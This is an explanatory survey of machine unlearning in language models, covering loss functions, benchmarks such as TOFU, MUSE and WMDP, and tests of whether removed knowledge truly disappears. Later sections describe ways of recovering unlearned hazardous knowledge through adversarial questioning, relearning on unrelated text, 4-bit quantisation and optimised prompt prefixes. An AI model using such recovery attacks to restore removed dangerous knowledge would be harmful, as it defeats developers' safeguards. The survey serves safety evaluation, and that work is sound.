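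Li and colleagues also steered the models by shifting their activations away from toxicity. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model scored 20.09 with weak steering, with a loss of 2.65. The clean model needed medium steering to reach a similar score of 20.41, with a higher loss of 2.72. This advantage mostly disappeared with stronger steering, where the 10% model scored 14.28 with a loss of 2.85 and the clean model 13.33 with a loss of 2.88. It persisted on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, where the same two settings gave scores of 8.19 and 19.82. The 10% model also resisted prompts designed to break its safeguards somewhat better, but only with strong steering, when such attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model.

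The models were small and trained on far less text than current ones, and the toxic data came from a single forum. The researchers say developers should find the right proportion by experiment and not copy the 10%. The approach also makes a developer more dependent on post-training. If the weights are public, users can run the more toxic base model directly, or try to undo the training that reduced its toxicity.

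## How unlearning is done

Most unlearning methods train a finished model a little further, using a loss with two terms. The first term falls as the model forgets the forget set F, and the second rises if the model gets worse on the retain set R:

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta; F) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta; R)$$

A higher λ protects the model's other abilities better but can slow the forgetting. The retain term is usually either the ordinary next-token loss on retain text or the KL divergence from the original model. The full retain set is nearly all of the training data, so developers use a small sample of it or a stand-in such as Wikipedia articles.

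The methods differ mainly in the forget term. Fan, Wang and colleagues compared twelve methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2027), using biosecurity texts as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. Each run took 125 training steps of four texts each, a tiny fraction of pre-training. They measured the results with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Nathaniel Li and others released in 2024. They also had the model answer WMDP questions in its own words and used a classifier to check whether each response implied the correct answer. Before unlearning, 70% did.

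### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget term is the pre-training loss with its sign reversed. Jang and others applied it to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2023). Each step moves the weights up the slope of the loss on the forget set instead of down, which makes the forget text less probable:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{next token}}(\theta; F)$$

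*Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes gradient ascent as unstable in large models and likely to damage unrelated abilities. One reason is that the reversed loss has no lower limit, because a token's probability can always halve again. Another is that the push on each token grows as the model forgets it. In ordinary training, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, so the push fades as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the push but keeps its size. A memorised token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while a token that has fallen to 0.01 gets a push of 0.99.

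The loss also does not specify what the model should write instead. Each step raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains the most and can end up with almost all the probability. Many tokens in the forget set don't need to be forgotten. In a sentence that gives someone's phone number, only the digits are private, but gradient ascent makes "number" and "is" less likely too. Qiu and colleagues describe methods that reduce this damage by selecting the key tokens or giving them more weight.

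In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) saw these problems when they used gradient ascent to stop OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, from giving harmful answers. After about 200 batches, the loss on the forget set had risen above 60, but the model still answered harmful questions. The loss measures only the answers in the forget set, so other harmful answers had presumably stayed likely. After about 1,000 batches, the model answered harmful questions with blank space or gibberish, but it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the word "Answer".

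The researchers then added two terms to the loss. One trains the model to give random, unrelated answers to the forget prompts. The other uses KL divergence to keep the model's output on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. KL divergence worked better for this than the next-token loss. They also found that the forget and retain sets should have the same format. If the forget set contains questions and the retain set contains pages from books, the model can learn to write nonsense whenever it sees a question.

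Yao and colleagues also tested the method on copyrighted text. They trained three models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, unlearned part of the book, and gave the models passages to continue. The original Llama 2 7B leaked text from the book in 81% of 100 attempts, as measured by word overlap. After gradient ascent with the KL term, it leaked no text, even for passages outside the forget set. The smallest model, OPT-1.3B, responded to each prompt from the book by repeating "Harry", but still wrote readable sentences when given passages from other novels. A larger OPT model produced blank space, or rows of quotation marks when the researchers added the random-answer term.

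This goes further than retraining would, because a model that had never seen the book would continue the passage in ordinary prose. Anyone who tries a passage can also see from the repeated "Harry" that the developer has tried to remove it. Yao and colleagues accept nonsense as the best available result when a developer has only examples of bad output. They argue that stopping harmful answers matters more than producing good ones, since a user can lose trust after one bad answer.

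Replacing the random answers with a fixed refusal, "I can't assist it," can make the responses more useful. With this change, OPT-1.3B gave harmful responses to 3% of unseen harmful prompts, compared with 53% originally and 7.5% after RLHF. The basic unlearning run took about 2% of the time that RLHF did. The comparison somewhat overstates unlearning's advantage, because a blank response counts as harmless and the classifier that judged harmfulness was trained on the dataset that supplied the forget set.

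### Replacing the unwanted text

Eldan and Russinovich took a different approach in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), which gives the model something else to predict. According to Lizzo and Heck, the researchers first train a copy of the model further on the Harry Potter books, the material they want to remove. Tokens that this copy scores higher than the original does are likely to be specific to the books. The researchers also replace names and expressions from the books with generic ones, so that "Hermione" might become "Emma", and use the model's predictions for this generic version as new labels for the original text. Finally, they fine-tune the model on the original text with these labels, so that it learns to continue a passage about Hogwarts as it would a passage about any other school.

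This is ordinary fine-tuning towards chosen targets, so the loss has a lower limit and training doesn't push the model to collapse into repetition. However, the generic text can be false. Yao and colleagues point out that a model trained this way may produce text calling Harry Potter an actor, a writer or a director. That mistake is fairly harmless when the character is fictional, but the same method could replace a real person's medical history with an invented one. The method also seems better suited to removing knowledge of novels than of dangerous science, because "Hogwarts" is easy to recognise as specific to the books, while a hazardous procedure may be described entirely in ordinary laboratory words.

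Training the model to say "I don't know" avoids false answers. The developer pairs each forget question x with a refusal y and uses the usual fine-tuning loss:

$$L_{\text{IDK}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

Training a model to give a fixed refusal requires questions, so Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the biosecurity texts into questions and answers. They tested a version that also trains the model to keep answering questions from the retain set. It cut the share of correct open responses from 70% to 7%, but had the worst overall balance of the twelve methods between forgetting and general ability. They suspect that maximising the probability of a fixed refusal is too strict.

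DPO can use the same material, with the refusal as the preferred response and the original answer as the rejected one. This training is less strict because it favors the refusal over the original answer without requiring the refusal to be nearly certain. DPO removed less, leaving the correct answer in 24% of open responses, but the model's scores in mathematics and instruction following stayed roughly the same. When Fan and colleagues ran DPO briefly before the stricter training, the model kept more of its general ability and unlearning remained effective. This reverses the usual order of post-training, in which supervised fine-tuning comes first.

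Reinforcement learning can also train refusals. According to Qiu and colleagues, the RULE method rewards the model for refusing questions about the forget set. Its training data also include difficult examples near the boundary between what the model should refuse and what it should answer. Reinforcement learning tends to carry over better to questions outside the training data, but it is slow and can be unstable.

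### Negative preference optimisation

Ruiqi Zhang and others proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) in 2024 as a more stable alternative to gradient ascent. It starts from the DPO loss, with the forget text as the rejected response. There may be no preferred response, so NPO drops that half of the comparison. Let r be the new probability of the forget text divided by its probability under the original model:

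$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \log r)$$

Since σ(−z) equals 1/(1 + eᶻ), the loss can be rewritten as:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

This can never fall below zero, whereas the gradient-ascent loss can fall forever. The original model does not change during training, so the slope of log r is the same as the slope of the text's log probability. Differentiating the loss gives:

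$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = W\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad W = \frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

NPO's update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by W, which shrinks as the text becomes less likely. The table shows the effect with β = 0.1.

| ln r | Probability of the text compared with the original | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 1 |
| −5 | About 150 times lower | 0.76 |
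| −20 | About 485 million times lower | 0.24 |
| −50 | About 5 × 10²¹ times lower | 0.013 |

At the start, NPO is identical to gradient ascent. By the last row, it pushes only about one seventy-fifth as hard, so the retain term can more easily outweigh it. This drop depends heavily on β. With β = 0.01, W would still be 0.76 at ln r = −50, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues searched values between 0.01 and 0.1.

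Because the ratio r covers the whole text, NPO eases off after a smaller drop in per-token probability on a long passage than on a short answer. For ln r to reach −20, each token's probability must fall by about a third on average in a 50-token passage, but by 98% in a five-token answer.

SimNPO, from Fan and others, changes this by dividing by the number of tokens in the text, |y|, and also drops the comparison with the original model:

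$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

The push now depends on how likely the text is, not on how far its probability has fallen. If q is the average probability per token (the geometric mean), the multiplier becomes:

$$W_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{1}{|y|} \cdot \frac{2 q^{\beta}}{1 + q^{\beta}}$$

With β = 1, the second factor is 0.95 for a text with q = 0.9 and 0.18 for a text of the same length with q = 0.1. SimNPO therefore gives more weight to text that the model has memorised well, while NPO starts with a multiplier of 1 for both texts. SimNPO's forget term also doesn't need the original model's probabilities, which saves memory or an extra calculation.

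Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO), which Mekala and others introduced in 2024, restores the preferred response that NPO leaves out. The model itself writes plausible alternative answers to the forget questions, and training uses these as the preferred responses and the original answers as the rejected ones. This gives the model a coherent reply to learn, but, as with *Who's Harry Potter?*, the reply may be untrue.

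On the biosecurity material, NPO reduced the share of correct open responses to 2%, and SimNPO reduced it to zero. Those figures alone don't show that these are the best methods, because a model that can't write a sentence also fails to give the right answer. Fan and colleagues print one such response from the NPO model, which consists of the string "@nate" repeated several times.

### Training that knows when to stop

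NPO's push fades but never reaches zero. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, propose a forget term that stops completely. It trains the model to be uncertain about the next token in the forget text, but only up to a limit:

$$L_f = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; \tau \ln V - H(p_t)\right)$$

H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities at position t, N is the number of tokens in the text, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The entropy is highest, at ln V, when every token is equally likely. The developer chooses τ between 0 and 1. If τ is 0.5 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the limit τ ln V is half of 11.76, or 5.88, which is the entropy of a choice between about 360 equally likely tokens. Once the entropy at a position reaches this limit, the term for that position is zero and no longer affects training.

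BLADE also adjusts the balance between forgetting and retention during training, so the developer doesn't have to guess it in advance, as they would with a fixed λ. Before each step on the forget set, the model takes several faster steps on the retain set to repair any damage. The weight on the retain term rises quickly if the retain loss exceeds a set limit and falls slowly afterwards.

BLADE's developers tested it on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model has to forget either the *Harry Potter* books or a collection of BBC news articles. Their score combines how well the model forgets that text with how much other knowledge it retains. On the books, BLADE scored 0.818 and SimNPO 0.753, and BLADE removed all the verbatim text covered by the test. On the news articles, another method, PDU, scored higher than BLADE.

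### Redirecting the model's activations

The methods described so far train on the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and others introduced in the same paper as WMDP, works on the activations inside the network:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F} \left\| a_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R} \left\| a_\theta(x) - a_{\text{ref}}(x) \right\|^2$$

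Here a(x) is the list of activations that text x produces at one chosen layer, and u is a random direction, drawn once and kept fixed. The number c sets how far the activations should move in that direction. The forget term pulls the activations for every forget text towards the same point, c·u, and the retain term keeps the activations for other text where they were in the original model.

For example, suppose a layer had only two activations. If a forget text produces (3, 1) and the target is (6, 8), the squared distance is 3² + 7² = 58, and training reduces it by moving the activations towards (6, 8). If a retain text produces (2, 5) in the original model, training penalises any change from (2, 5). After enough training, later layers receive much the same signal for every forget text, and that signal contains little information about the text's content.

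RMU computes the loss at one layer ℓ and changes weights only in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. According to Qiu and colleagues, RMU's developers found this sufficient and chose ℓ by trying different layers. The method works less well in deeper layers when c is fixed, so a later version makes c proportional to the size of the original activations.

In Fan and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered the share of correct open responses from 70% to 16%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of WMDP was 27% afterwards, close to the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. Multiple-choice accuracy was nearly the same after NPO, at 28%, but NPO damaged general knowledge much more. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, the RMU model scored 60% and the NPO model 46%.

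The contrast was even larger when the researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 14B:

| Test | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, open responses | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 72% | 76% |
| GSM8K (mathematics, written answers) | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval (following explicit requirements) | 14% | 45% |

The two models score almost equally well on the multiple-choice tests, although the NPO model could not solve a single school mathematics problem. These tests check only which option a model selects, and a model can still select one when it can no longer write a coherent answer. Fan and colleagues found that in the Llama models, NPO had lowered the token scores of all four options together, while RMU had kept them closer to their original levels but changed their order. A developer who relied on WMDP and MMLU alone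 could easily release a model that had lost most of its usefulness.

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to choose the layers more systematically. The method asks the model a question, adds noise to the input until the model answers incorrectly, and then restores the original activations of one component at a time. If restoring a component brings back the correct answer, that component probably helps to supply the knowledge. KUDA uses these results to select the layers whose MLPs matter most, then changes only the last matrix of each selected MLP. Unlike RMU, which pulls the activations towards a random point, it pushes them away from their original position.

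KUDA also removes the parts of each update that would most affect retained knowledge. Suppose retain texts always give a layer inputs of the form (k, 0). An update that changes only how the layer handles the second number will not change its output for those texts. Real inputs are less regular, and knowledge to keep may overlap with knowledge to remove, so the method allows some interference. Fang and colleagues report that KUDA removed nearly all the target knowledge while reducing general performance by 1.7% on WMDP and 3.1% on MUSE.

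### Leaving the weights alone

A developer can also change what goes into the model or what comes out of it. The simplest way is to add an instruction telling the model to refuse questions on a certain subject. A small program can detect such questions and add the instruction only when needed. Qiu and colleagues say this works with little extra computation but may fail against deliberate attacks.

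In-context unlearning uses examples instead of an instruction, and it suits tasks in which the model assigns labels. If the forget set contains a film review labelled "positive", the developer begins each prompt with that review labelled "negative", followed by several other reviews with their correct labels. The wrong label is meant to cancel what the model learned from the review, and the correct ones help it stay accurate on everything else. Anyone who can edit the prompt can do this, even with a commercial model whose weights are secret. However, the examples take up space in every prompt, and it is unclear how the method would work for text that has no label to reverse, such as a novel.

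Soft prompts replace the written examples with a few lists of numbers like those the network uses internally to represent tokens. The developer trains these numbers with a loss for forgetting and retention but keeps the model's weights fixed. A related method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect prompts about the forbidden subject and corrupts the internal representations of selected tokens so that the model cannot process them properly. Both methods need more access than a commercial chat service normally gives, because the developer has to insert numbers in place of words.

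Developers can also intervene between layers. Qiu and colleagues describe work that uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into more interpretable features. The researchers look for features that respond strongly to the forget set but hardly at all to the retain set, and force them to negative values while the model runs. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires full access to the model.

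### Auxiliary models

Another approach uses small models to correct the large one token by token, much as DExperts steers a model away from insults. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) trains one small model, p, on data that includes the forget set and another, q, on data without it. The difference between their outputs estimates what the large model learned from the forget set. The method then applies the DExperts formula to the large model's output, with q as the expert and p as the anti-expert. A correction strength α of about 1.5 worked best in the researchers' tests.

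The two small models should differ only in whether they have seen the forget set. For the MUSE tests, Merchant and Levy trained p on the forget set and q on the retain set. In another benchmark, TOFU, the retain set was about nine times larger than the forget set. Training each model on a separate set would have given them very different amounts of data, so they trained p on both sets and q only on the retain set.

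If the large model has N weights and each of the two small ones has n, the small models increase the computation per token by a fraction of about 2n/N. Two 1-billion-weight models add about 3% to the computation for a 70-billion-weight model, but two 1.3-billion-weight models add 37% for a 7-billion-weight one. In Merchant and Levy's tests on servers with eight GPUs, the delay for users generally rose by less than 0.1%. Lizzo and Heck are less positive about this kind of method because it requires keeping several models in memory.

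Merchant and Levy's method was slightly better than earlier ones at removing knowledge of the news articles in MUSE, but less effective at preventing verbatim copying. Even a table of three-word sequences, which needs almost no computing, worked well on some MUSE tests, though it failed almost completely on TOFU's more complex questions. The researchers suggest using such tables to block exact copies of copyrighted text, and small neural networks to block facts that a model could express in many ways.

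Too much unlearning can distort a model's predictions. An investor might want to test a trading strategy on data from before the 2008 financial crisis, using a model with no information about the crisis. If people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, the model should give roughly the same estimate. If unlearning is too strong, the estimate will be lower, because the model has been trained to avoid the subject. The right value of α is therefore the one that brings the model closest to a retrained model.

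The developer can build the correction into the large model's weights by training the model to imitate its own corrected output on the forget set. This takes more computation at the start but removes the need to run the small models afterwards. In Merchant and Levy's tests, the new model kept most of the improvement. They recommend the extra training only for services that will handle many requests.

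### Cost, damage and access

The choice of method depends partly on what a developer can change and how many people will use the model.

| Method | What the developer needs | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO | Weights, forget text and some retain text | A short training run | Incoherent output and loss of other abilities |
| Generic text or refusals | Weights and suitable replacement responses | A short training run and preparation of the responses | False answers, or incomplete removal |
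| RMU | Weights and activations | A short training run on a few layers | Sensitive to the choice of layer and settings |
| Instructions and in-context examples | Control of the prompt | A longer prompt for each request | Deliberate attacks can get round them |
| Soft prompts | Access to the model's internal input | Training a few lists of numbers | The weights keep the knowledge |
| Auxiliary models | The large model's token scores, plus forget and retain data | Extra computing for every token | The weights keep the knowledge unless the developer retrains them |

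Fan and colleagues rank RMU first for its balance between forgetting and general ability. Members of the same team developed SimNPO and two other variants of NPO, so the ranking does not favour their own methods. But it is based mainly on one type of knowledge and one 8-billion-weight model, and the order can change with the task. On the *Harry Potter* part of MUSE, NPO removed far more of the material to forget, scoring 2.1 on questions about it compared with 24.4 for RMU. It kept slightly less of the material to retain, scoring 55.3 compared with 59.6. RMU may be the better choice for a broad subject such as biosecurity, and NPO for a particular text.

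Developers also have to plan for repeated deletion requests. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran four rounds of unlearning on the BBC articles and also tried a forget set four times as large. BLADE remained stable in both tests, while the strongest competing method collapsed. In similar tests, Merchant and Levy found that most methods performed about equally well, except for gradient ascent with a simple retain term. The disagreement may come from the choice of competing methods or settings, so it is not yet clear how many rounds of unlearning a model can withstand.

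BLADE keeps all its changes in a LoRA add-on. Its developers present this as an advantage because switching the add-on off can undo a mistake or help find the cause of a problem. Qiu and colleagues see it as a weakness because users may also be able to switch the add-on off. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent this, but if a company publishes the model and the add-on as separate files, users can leave the add-on out.

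## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone

An unlearning method can remove knowledge from a model's weights, or it can leave the knowledge there but stop the model from using it. The two outcomes can look identical in ordinary conversation, but knowledge that is only hidden may return when somebody asks in an unusual way, compresses the model or trains it a little further.

### The standard score

Researchers usually start by testing unlearning on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language models. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are invented, a model can learn about them only by being fine-tuned on this material. The model then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. The set-up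 imitates a deletion request from a private person who is mentioned on only one or two web pages.

The main measure is the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers to a question q with the right one:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

The five answers âᵢ are wrong, and ã is a paraphrase of the right answer. The researchers use a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the original answer unusually likely. Raising each probability to the power of one over the number of tokens gives an average per token, which keeps longer answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

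Suppose that, before unlearning, the right answer to a question about an author's birthplace has an average token probability of 0.4, and the wrong answers average 0.1. The truth ratio is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so the right answer is much more probable than the wrong ones. If unlearning changes these figures to 0.32 and 0.30, the ratio is 0.94, and the right and wrong answers are almost equally probable. A ratio of 3 would be a worse result than 0.94, because a model that consistently gives the right answer a lower probability than the wrong ones still contains information about which answer is right.

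TOFU compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never trained on the forgotten authors. Researchers calculate the truth ratio for every question about those authors in both models, then apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two distributions of ratios. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 counts as good forgetting.

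A high p-value does not prove that the models are the same. Suppose half of the reference model's truth ratios are below 0.8, compared with three quarters of the unlearned model's, and the gap is largest at that point. This gap of 25 percentage points gives a p-value of about 0.165 with the 40 questions about two authors, which most researchers would not treat as significant, but a p-value below one in a billion with the 400 questions about 20 authors. A good score on the smallest task may therefore mean only that there were too few questions to detect a difference. Two models can also have the same truth ratios and differ in other ways.

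To check for damage, TOFU tests the model on the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. It combines the results in a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.57 but a harmonic mean of 0.24. Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods and concluded that none was effective.

MUSE, the benchmark based on BBC news articles and the *Harry Potter* books, covers more kinds of failure. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) lists six measures: verbatim memorisation, knowledge memorisation, privacy leakage, preservation of utility, scalability and sustainability. The first two test whether the model can still copy the text or answer questions about it. Privacy leakage is whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. Scalability concerns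 larger forget sets, and sustainability concerns repeated deletion requests.

### Questions designed to get the answer

Both benchmarks use plain questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether models with high forget quality also withstand deliberate attempts to extract the answers. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied six unlearning methods within OpenUnlearning, a software framework that runs different methods and measures under the same conditions.

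Two of the methods, soft prompts and in-context examples, do not change the weights. Their forget quality was modest for forgetting two authors, at 0.27 and 0.41, and fell below 0.01 for 20 authors. The researchers tested the other four methods further by asking the 40 questions about two authors in eight adversarial styles. One language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. Another scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as leaks.

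| Method | Forget quality | Responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO had almost perfect forget quality, yet its leak rate was only 13 points lower than with no unlearning. Forget quality is evidently a poor measure of how well a model resists determined questioning.

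The leak rates are less certain. The 87.5% gives the top of the scale, but the bottom would be the rate for a model that had never seen the authors, and such a model might sometimes guess well enough to exceed 0.2. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model correctly said that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his surname. When a person checked ten responses, the automatic judge agreed with seven of the verdicts. In the other three cases, it counted two plausible but false answers as leaks and missed one real leak.

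Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages without adding any adversarial wording. Of 1,116 responses, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. This test used a different measure, word overlap with the reference answer, so the two sets of figures are not comparable and the low rate does not show that translation is a weak attack. No response in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese counted as a leak. If the models replied in those languages and the program compared their words with an English reference, even a correct answer would have scored close to zero.

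### Retraining on other facts

Prompts can only show what a model reveals under the particular wording that someone tried. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, looked for knowledge in the weights themselves. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the true answer Y is zero:

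$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it using facts that cannot be inferred from one another. For example, knowing the year of one historical event is little help in working out the year of another. They apply unlearning to all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining does not supply those answers, so if the model gets them right, they must have remained in the model after unlearning.

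They applied this relearning test to Llama 3 8B after three kinds of unlearning: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They chose settings that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pre-training, this rate was at least 88% with every method. The facts covered dates of events, academic subjects and the hazardous topics in WMDP.

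The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of the 88% recovery rate. If the original model scored 65%, a model that guessed among four options would score 25%, a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which is 80% of the way from guessing to the original score. Most of the knowledge was still there, even after correcting for guessing. Retraining brought back much of the knowledge of dates even when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

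The result was different for invented people's birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of the birthday information. TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning. Success on TOFU may therefore be weak evidence that a method can remove a phone number or a hazardous procedure that a model learned in pre-training.

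A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so relearning some facts would not bring back the others.

The retraining text can be even less related to the missing knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Zephyr 7B, an open model, unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They then trained it briefly on general information from public articles, after checking that this text did not directly answer any test question. GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers to 70 questions was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning and 5.2 after retraining. With NPO instead of gradient ascent, the score fell to 1 and then rose to 5.08.

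These scores measure how relevant an answer is to the question, so they could have risen partly because the model went from writing gibberish to writing readable sentences again. Another experiment by Hu and colleagues is easier to interpret. After unlearning, Llama 2 7B answered a question about Hermione Granger with the name "Emily". When they trained it on *Harry Potter* passages that never mention Hermione, it produced her name again. Relearning recovered the missing name in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, but less often after longer unlearning. Removal is therefore partly a matter of degree, although longer unlearning also tends to do more damage.

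### Compression to 4 bits

Knowledge can also return without any training. Developers and users often quantise a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Four bits allow only 16 values, so quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest one.

Suppose compression rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of values running from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3, and compression cancels the change. A move from 0.34 to 0.36 survives because the new weight rounds to 0.4. Compression is most likely to undo unlearning that makes many small changes. A low learning rate and a strong retain term both tend to keep changes small, so the settings that protect a model's other abilities can also make the unlearning easier to undo.

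In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) list quantisation, a form of compression that may revive unlearned knowledge, among the threats their experiments did not cover. A developer who plans to release a compressed version of a model should repeat the unlearning tests on that version, since results for the full model may not apply.

### Tests that may supply the answers

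Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some tests teach a model the knowledge they are meant to recover. One of their experiments shows a weakness in TOFU, which several of them also worked on. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it had never encountered.

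GPT-4 wrote all the biographies, so they probably share patterns that help a model guess. Maini and colleagues had noticed such patterns in an early batch of 50 authors, where most were born between 1970 and 1980 and words such as "echoes" and "whispers" kept appearing in the book titles. They varied the later biographies by fixing details such as birthplace and genre in advance, but some patterns apparently remained.

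Feng and colleagues raise a similar concern about prompts optimised by computer search. Jakub Łucki and others found a 100-token text that, when placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, so the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 questions amount to about 1,430 bits. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 15 bits per token, or 1,500 bits for the whole text, so the text could in principle hold the answers. But 1,500 bits is an upper limit, and the search used fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have encoded the answers to all the others.

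In their next, more persuasive experiment, an optimised text raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though that model had not been through unlearning. Such a gain therefore does not prove that unlearning hid knowledge.

The answer format also affects the score. With an optimised text in the prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when choosing a letter but 26.3% when writing the answer. A model may be able to recognise a correct answer that it cannot produce. Whether that counts as a failure of unlearning depends on the use, because someone looking for dangerous instructions needs a model that can write them, not just pick the right option.

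The objection applies most directly to optimised prompts and to relearning tests on TOFU. It may also affect some of Gupta and colleagues' results, because some of their prompts gave the model part of the context and asked it to continue. It applies less to Deeb and Roger's work, because their birthday control showed that retraining taught a model little about people it had never seen. They had no such control for facts from pre-training, but they chose facts that were hard to infer from one another and retrained the original model in the same way.

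The objection is also hard to reconcile with how little training is sometimes enough to restore accuracy. Feng and colleagues describe a test by Łucki and others in which RMU had lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples can hardly teach a model the biology, though they can restore its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

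### Damage to other knowledge

Unlearning can leave hazardous knowledge in place and still damage harmless knowledge. Ko and colleagues use the term "knowledge holes" for questions outside the forget set that the original model answered well but the unlearned model answers badly. They looked for these holes by writing harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. For instance, a text about mixing dangerous substances might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. An automatic judge scored the responses from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer. The original models never scored 1 on these questions.

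| Method | Nearby questions that scored 1 | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 38.5% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 75.2% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

The RMU model had a different forget set and base model, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. It lost only about one point on MMLU but failed on nearly half of the nearby questions. For example, it could not coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences.

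Ko and colleagues also trained a language model to search for further failures on less closely related subjects. They kept only questions on which the unlearned model had already failed, and 75 remained after they removed invalid and repetitive ones. The RMU model scored 1 on 98.7% of these questions. Because of this selection, the result shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

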